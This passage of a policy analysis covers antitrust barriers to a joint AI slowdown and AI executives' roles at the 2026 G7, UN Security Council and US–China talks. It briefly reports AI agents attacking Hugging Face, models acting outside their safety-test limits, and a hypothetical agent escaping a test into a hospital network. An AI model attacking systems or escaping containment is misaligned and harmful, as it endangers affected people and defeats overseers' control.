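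The case still has an obvious weakness, because the executives endorsed a general direction without agreeing on terms, and courts do not treat a shared opinion as a conspiracy. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement, and not one company's worries about its own security, delayed some model or made it work less well. A detailed joint plan would have made both the conspiracy and its effects easier to prove, so the suit may discourage the companies from agreeing on specifics even if they win.

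Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety. He is defending competition in court, but part of his objection is the same as Karpf's, that companies should not set the limit themselves.

### Waivers, guidance and a legal duty to stop

The narrow waiver that Amodei asked for would help companies share information about dangerous behaviour in their models. It would do less for a joint limit, because it would allow companies to talk but not to restrict output together. A Justice Department promise not to prosecute would also not stop subscribers from suing, and Felstead points out that federal enforcement decisions do not bind state attorneys general.

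Official guidance has similar limits. In 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened a public inquiry into how competitors may work together, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. New guidelines could describe when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. That would reassure company lawyers, but a judge could disagree with the agencies' view.

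Felstead would prefer a law requiring frontier developers to stop when their models cross set capability thresholds. A company that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring with anyone. It would not need a contract with its rivals, because the law would bind them too, including a company like Meta that would refuse to sign one. The regulator would do the testing and impose the penalties as ordinary law enforcement, whereas under a private scheme these would create evidence of a conspiracy.

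Congress would have to write the duty carefully. If a law merely allowed companies to coordinate, they would also need an explicit exemption. If it required each company to choose a threshold, as California's law on safety frameworks largely does, companies that agreed on the same threshold would have no protection. Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow, because the AI industry is already concentrated and competitors could use safety as a pretext to keep prices up or newcomers out. In June he saw no sign that Congress was about to act. Amodei's November principles would create duties of this kind, including thresholds that block training, but they are only an outline for a law.

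### Whether a treaty would remove the problem

Signing a treaty would not by itself protect a company from a suit under the Sherman Act. That protection would have to come from American law, and a treaty could lead to it in several ways.

If the United States promised China to enforce a cap, and Congress passed a law imposing it, American companies would be safe because they were obeying the law, whether or not they had signed anything. If companies signed a linked agreement with the treaty's technical body and Congress passed no law, they would be in much the same position as companies that had each signed a contract with a common auditor. The agreement might even help a plaintiff, since it would put the limit, the inspection rules and the penalties in one document. Congress could solve this by approving the agreement and exempting whatever companies did to carry it out.

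A president could not safely offer that antitrust exemption without Congress. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Japanese and European steelmakers gave the State Department written promises to limit their exports to the United States. A consumer group sued, and in *Consumers Union v. Rogers* (1973) a federal judge wrote that the executive branch had no authority to exempt the arrangement from antitrust law. Congress then protected the steelmakers from antitrust liability in the Trade Act of 1974.

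American legislation would not remove the antitrust risk abroad. The European Union's ban on anti-competitive agreements expressly covers those that limit "technical development", which describes a joint AI slowdown more directly than anything in the Sherman Act. Companies that sold models in Europe would want the EU to join the treaty or grant its own exemption.

Including companies could still save time if governments did the work in the right order. Competitors can lawfully and jointly ask Congress to impose a duty to stop, and each can separately tell officials how it would measure compliance. Congress could then pass the duty and the exemption in one law, to take effect when China accepted the same limit. After that, the companies could sign the inspection agreement without guessing how a court would rule on it.

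## AI executives at the G7, the Security Council and the US–China talks in 2026

American AI companies would struggle to agree lawfully on a slowdown without government help. Their chief executives met governments in three settings in 2026. The executives had a different status in each setting and no vote in any of them.

| Setting | The executives' standing | What they could do | What followed |
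|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit in Evian, 17 June | Guests at a working lunch with heads of government | Make proposals and meet leaders privately | Further talks among democracies |
| UN Security Council, 23 September | Invited briefers | Give information and make requests | Speeches in reply from member states |
| US–China talks, May to November | Members of a presidential delegation, and dinner guests | Talk to officials informally | A plan for an incident channel and an understanding on military AI, both between governments |

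### Lunch with the G7

On 17 June, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, and of several partner countries held an hours-long working lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Evian, France. Trump brought three cabinet members, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman sat beside Trump and was the first executive to speak. Altman also met separately with many of the leaders. French President Emmanuel Macron posed for photographs with Altman, Amodei and Meta's Alexandr Wang much as he would with visiting presidents.

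Axios' *New global order* (2026) calls the companies "the equivalent of nation-states", but they did not have the legal standing of states. Altman told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company and would be governed by American law. The format was not entirely new, since G7 leaders had held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011 (Kirton, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, 2026).

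A dispute over access to American models made the lunch more urgent. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models, Mythos and Fable. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice. The other governments had just learned that Washington could take away models their banks and security agencies wanted. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which selected countries or companies could use advanced American models despite the restrictions.

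The three leading developers made overlapping proposals:

- Altman wanted an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse models' capabilities and risks impartially, and help states to cooperate.
- Hassabis wanted a "U.S.-led standards body" that worked closely with other democracies.
- Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". According to an anonymous source quoted in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), he proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and a trade in chips that excluded China.

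Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. He agreed that the United States could lead the coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

The proposals offered something to almost every participant. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models. The companies would keep their foreign customers and might face one set of rules instead of eight, and Washington would be in charge. But none of the three executives is reported to have proposed a limit on training, and a body without China could not impose one on the Chinese developers that American companies say they fear.

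Macron said afterwards that a group of democracies would build a platform for setting common standards, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). However, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) does not mention a standards body. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks further with financial institutions and technology companies.

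On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still talking to G7 counterparts about setting up a safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. Their French chair issued a statement that listed a high-level coordination group as one option and otherwise relied on existing bodies and voluntary work with developers (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The ministers discussed what developers should do before and after releasing a model, but not whether to stop development.

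### Wheeler's conditions for accepting the offer

In his Brookings commentary, Tom Wheeler described the companies' offer as self-serving but worth accepting if governments and civil society took part, governments oversaw the process, and the resulting standards were enforceable. He expected the companies to prefer purely technical standards, because these would solve their problem of conflicting national rules and let governments appear to be acting.

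Wheeler gives two precedents. The first is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. A country that ignores them risks being blacklisted, which deters banks. The second is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose capital rules national regulators enforce. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a larger group of countries, founded the committee in 1974. Wheeler mistakenly writes that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee responded to that crisis with new rules, known as Basel III.

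The correct founding date makes the precedent less encouraging. The Basel Committee published its first capital standard in 1988, 14 years after it was founded, and by 2008 it had decades of experience that a new AI body would lack. Like the Financial Stability Board, it has no commercial banks as members, so its enforceable standards are better evidence for consulting AI companies closely than for giving them a seat.

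Wheeler's enforcement condition is also a problem because blacklisting works on a country that needs foreign banks, but the leading AI developers are American and Washington would lead the proposed body. He does not explain who would punish an American company if the American government preferred not to.

### Briefers at the Security Council

The UN Security Council can invite outsiders to give it information, but only its 15 member states vote. On 23 September France convened a meeting on AI, where Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face head Clément Delangue spoke.

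Amodei proposed that countries start with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). He also wanted common standards for testing models and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

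Verification is the request that would most help a restraint agreement, because a cap on training would depend on it. The ban on AI-made biological weapons would require little change from the companies, since they don't sell help with making such weapons and already try to prevent that use. Both executives said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat, but neither is reported to have named a limit that governments should impose.

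The member states drew different conclusions from the briefing, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) shows:

| Speaker | Reply |
|---|---|
| Ed Miliband, British foreign secretary | The companies are right that preventing disaster cannot be left to them. Britain will seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | The world must regulate AI as it did the atom. |
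| Lewis Brown, Liberian ambassador | Hesitation now could lead to catastrophe later. |
| Fu Cong, Chinese ambassador | Countries should choose their own AI technology and should not form an exclusive "clique". |
| Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Fears of losing control are no reason to pause development or create new global governance. |

Pakistan's foreign minister supported human control of AI but warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls and of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. In July, Pakistan had helped found a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

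Fu's warning about a clique also fits the coalition that American executives had proposed in Evian. Amodei wanted to leave China out of the chip trade there, but at the UN he asked for agreements that every country could join. The two proposals are compatible, because a government can restrict sales to a rival and still agree with it not to build biological weapons. But Chinese officials had reason to doubt that someone who wanted to exclude China from the chip trade would design those agreements fairly.

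Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States and China are permanent members of the Council, so either can veto a resolution. The executives could therefore describe the danger to the world's governments, but they could not bypass the US government.

### The charge of setting their own terms

Five days after the briefing, PBS News published the Associated Press report *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). In it, experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

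There was some evidence for this. Both companies had released new models in the week or so since their chief executives called for a slower pace. Amodei said in his speech that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing AI's risks. Roytburg notes that a few rich companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Both companies also sell closed models, which customers can use but not download.

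Delangue's speech to the Council showed that another company might want something different. He said that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. He considered control of AI by a few companies and countries a greater danger than AI becoming powerful. Hugging Face distributes open models, so he also had a commercial interest.

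The charge is less convincing if it means that the companies wanted to escape outside control. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Both men also asked for international rules that their president had rejected a day earlier, which was unlikely to win them favour in Washington. It is fairer to say that they asked governments to take charge while suggesting most of the agenda themselves, which they could do as briefers without accepting any obligation in return.

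### Four US–China meetings

In the US–China talks, the two governments did the negotiating. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November, and Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng prepared the second summit.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May | They discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it. | Separate national accounts |
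| Bessent and He, New York, 20 September | They set up the dialogue. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. | Statements to reporters |
| Trump and Xi, Washington, from 24 September | They agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. | Announcements by both governments |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November | They agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. | Bessent's account in a television interview |

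The May visit produced few details. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the White House's account was mainly about economic ties. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced little about the planned dialogue.

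By September the public and private American positions had diverged. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail, though his Treasury secretary had already proposed the incident system. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Later on 26 September both governments announced the incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

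The Shenzhen understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, so it would not require a company to change a training run. Its scope is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then speaking only of major operations. An AI system that chose and struck a single truck on its own, during a battle a general had ordered, would break the first version but probably not the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

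BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. A treaty banning superintelligence would need to define it.

### Delegations and dinners

American executives do not seem to have taken part in the US–China talks. Published accounts of the negotiations name only officials. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Apple's Tim Cook did travel to Beijing in May, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Both were also expected at the state dinner for Xi in September, as were Altman and Elon Musk. Executives may well have influenced the talks in private, as companies often do, but a place at the dinner is poor evidence that they did.

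Bessent announced the American proposal for the incident channel on 20 September, three days before Amodei and Altman requested a similar channel at the UN. Their speeches therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, though earlier conversations could have.

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan. The gap is practical as well as political, because a company will often know about an incident before its government does. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several cases since the Hugging Face attack in which models, including Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, acted outside the limits of their safety tests.

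If a Kimi agent escaped from a test into an American hospital's network and Moonshot noticed first, Beijing could warn Washington only after Moonshot told Beijing. The hospital would need the warning within hours. The same delay could occur if an American company's agent entered a Chinese network. California's 15-day reporting deadline for most incidents is too long for such cases, and developers report to the state rather than to the officials who would run a channel to China.

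Company participation could therefore make this agreement work faster. Both governments could require their developers to report serious incidents immediately to the office that operates the channel, and company engineers could help decide what counts as serious. The developers would need a way to contact the office, but they would not need to sign the agreement or have a vote on it.

Even a quick report would be useless if nobody answered. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the new mechanism could still help because it does not require the two countries to trust each other first. The mechanism would need named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures.

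### Chips as part of the bargain

A chip maker such as Nvidia has an unusual position in these talks because governments bargain over its sales. According to Roytburg, Xi’s main requests in September included looser American controls on advanced chips. Washington could offer looser controls in return for inspections or a training cap. Nvidia would gain from such an offer even if it disliked the cap.

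Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China show how little control the seller has, since Nvidia needed Beijing's permission as well as Washington's. Stan reports that Washington allowed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Very few had arrived by July, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. In November Bessent blamed a lack of Chinese orders and said that China was trying to build its own supply.

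Trading chips for restraint would also be awkward, because each batch would increase what China could do if the agreement failed. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, so a company with its full allowance of 75,000 H200s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the cap in the MIRI draft, in about four hours. Washington would therefore want to deliver the chips in stages and stop if inspectors found a breach.

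American companies would disagree about this trade. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Amodei wants to keep the best ones out. If both had seats at the talks, one American company would ask for a concession that another considered dangerous. The government would have to choose between them anyway, and it might prefer to do so before meeting Chinese officials.

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. With chips still under negotiation, the other side may learn more from Nvidia's presence in a delegation about what is for sale than about who will accept restraint.

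### Equal seats and unequal independence

Altman and Amodei called for international AI rules the day after the US president rejected such rules at the same institution. American companies can publicly disagree with the president because the law protects their speech and they can find allies in Congress, the courts and the press. They have less independence when the government issues a legal order. Anthropic complied with one in June by shutting down two of its best models, even though this must have been expensive.

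Chinese developers have much less room to disagree in public. The Communist Party and the state it directs can influence a company through licences, investment, party organisations inside the company and pressure on its managers. In October 2020 Jack Ma, a founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted a huge share sale by Ant Group, the financial company he controlled. This episode would probably discourage the head of a Chinese AI developer from contradicting Xi at the Security Council.

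The H200 case supports the same conclusion. Alibaba had American permission to buy H200 chips that would have helped it compete, but the Chinese government blocked their import.

Even so, not every Chinese company is an arm of the government. Chinese developers compete hard with each other, and officials may not know everything they do. In September three American security agencies accused six of these developers of copying American models' outputs on a large scale, probably with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. Even if the American account is right, the government's awareness of the copying would not mean that it ordered it.

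Equal numbers of seats would still favour Beijing. Suppose a linked agreement gives three American and three Chinese companies one vote each on inspection rules. If the Chinese companies vote together, Beijing needs only one American company to win, while Washington would need a Chinese company to vote against its own government. An American company might side with the Chinese companies for commercial reasons, such as keeping its training methods from inspectors.

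The talks would also reveal more about the American side than the Chinese side. Chinese negotiators could hear Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia disagree and work out which concession would divide them, while American negotiators would probably hear the same official position from each Chinese participant. A visible split can help a foreign government identify the other side's win-set, the range of agreements that side could ratify at home.

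American companies' independence from their government also has a benefit. When Amodei says that outsiders can inspect a frontier company without ruining it, Chinese officials may take him more seriously than an American diplomat, because his own company would be inspected. But his usefulness as a go-between is limited. He wrote in his September plan that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the industry's call for a slowdown as fearmongering.

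Chinese companies' dependence on Beijing could make compliance easier. If Beijing sincerely accepted a cap, Moonshot and Alibaba would have little chance of defeating it through lobbying, whereas American companies did defeat the strictest parts of the bills in New York and California. But Beijing might accept a cap and then let a favoured company break it. That company's signature would offer little extra protection, because the government responsible for enforcing the cap would be helping to conceal the breach.

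### How quickly the talks moved

The US–China talks, from which AI executives were mostly absent, produced a more definite result than the G7 process, in which they took part. The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel about 19 weeks after the Beijing summit. The G7 statement, which came about 18 weeks after the Evian lunch, included a coordination group as one option.

This does not show that leaving companies out saves time. The channel involved only two governments and restricted nobody. The standards body involved many more governments, and by September its proposed leader, the United States, was saying that it opposed new global governance. The companies had proposed the body themselves, so their resistance did not cause the delay, but their enthusiasm did little to overcome Washington's reluctance.

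Neither process required a company to give up a model, so neither tested whether companies would obstruct a cap or help implement one. Kirton puts G7 members' compliance with their AI and quantum technology commitments from 2018 and 2025 at 74%. That rate is respectable, but the commitments were voluntary, and governments find it easier to keep a promise to cooperate than to shut down a profitable training run. The incident channel has no comparable compliance record yet.

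The summits in Beijing and Shenzhen were just over six months apart, which is quick for diplomacy but long enough for better algorithms to weaken any computing cap set in May.

ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed competition over technology among the hard questions that the Washington summit left unresolved, and the Shenzhen meeting did not resolve it either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are the main unfinished business that AsiaOne mentions for that meeting.
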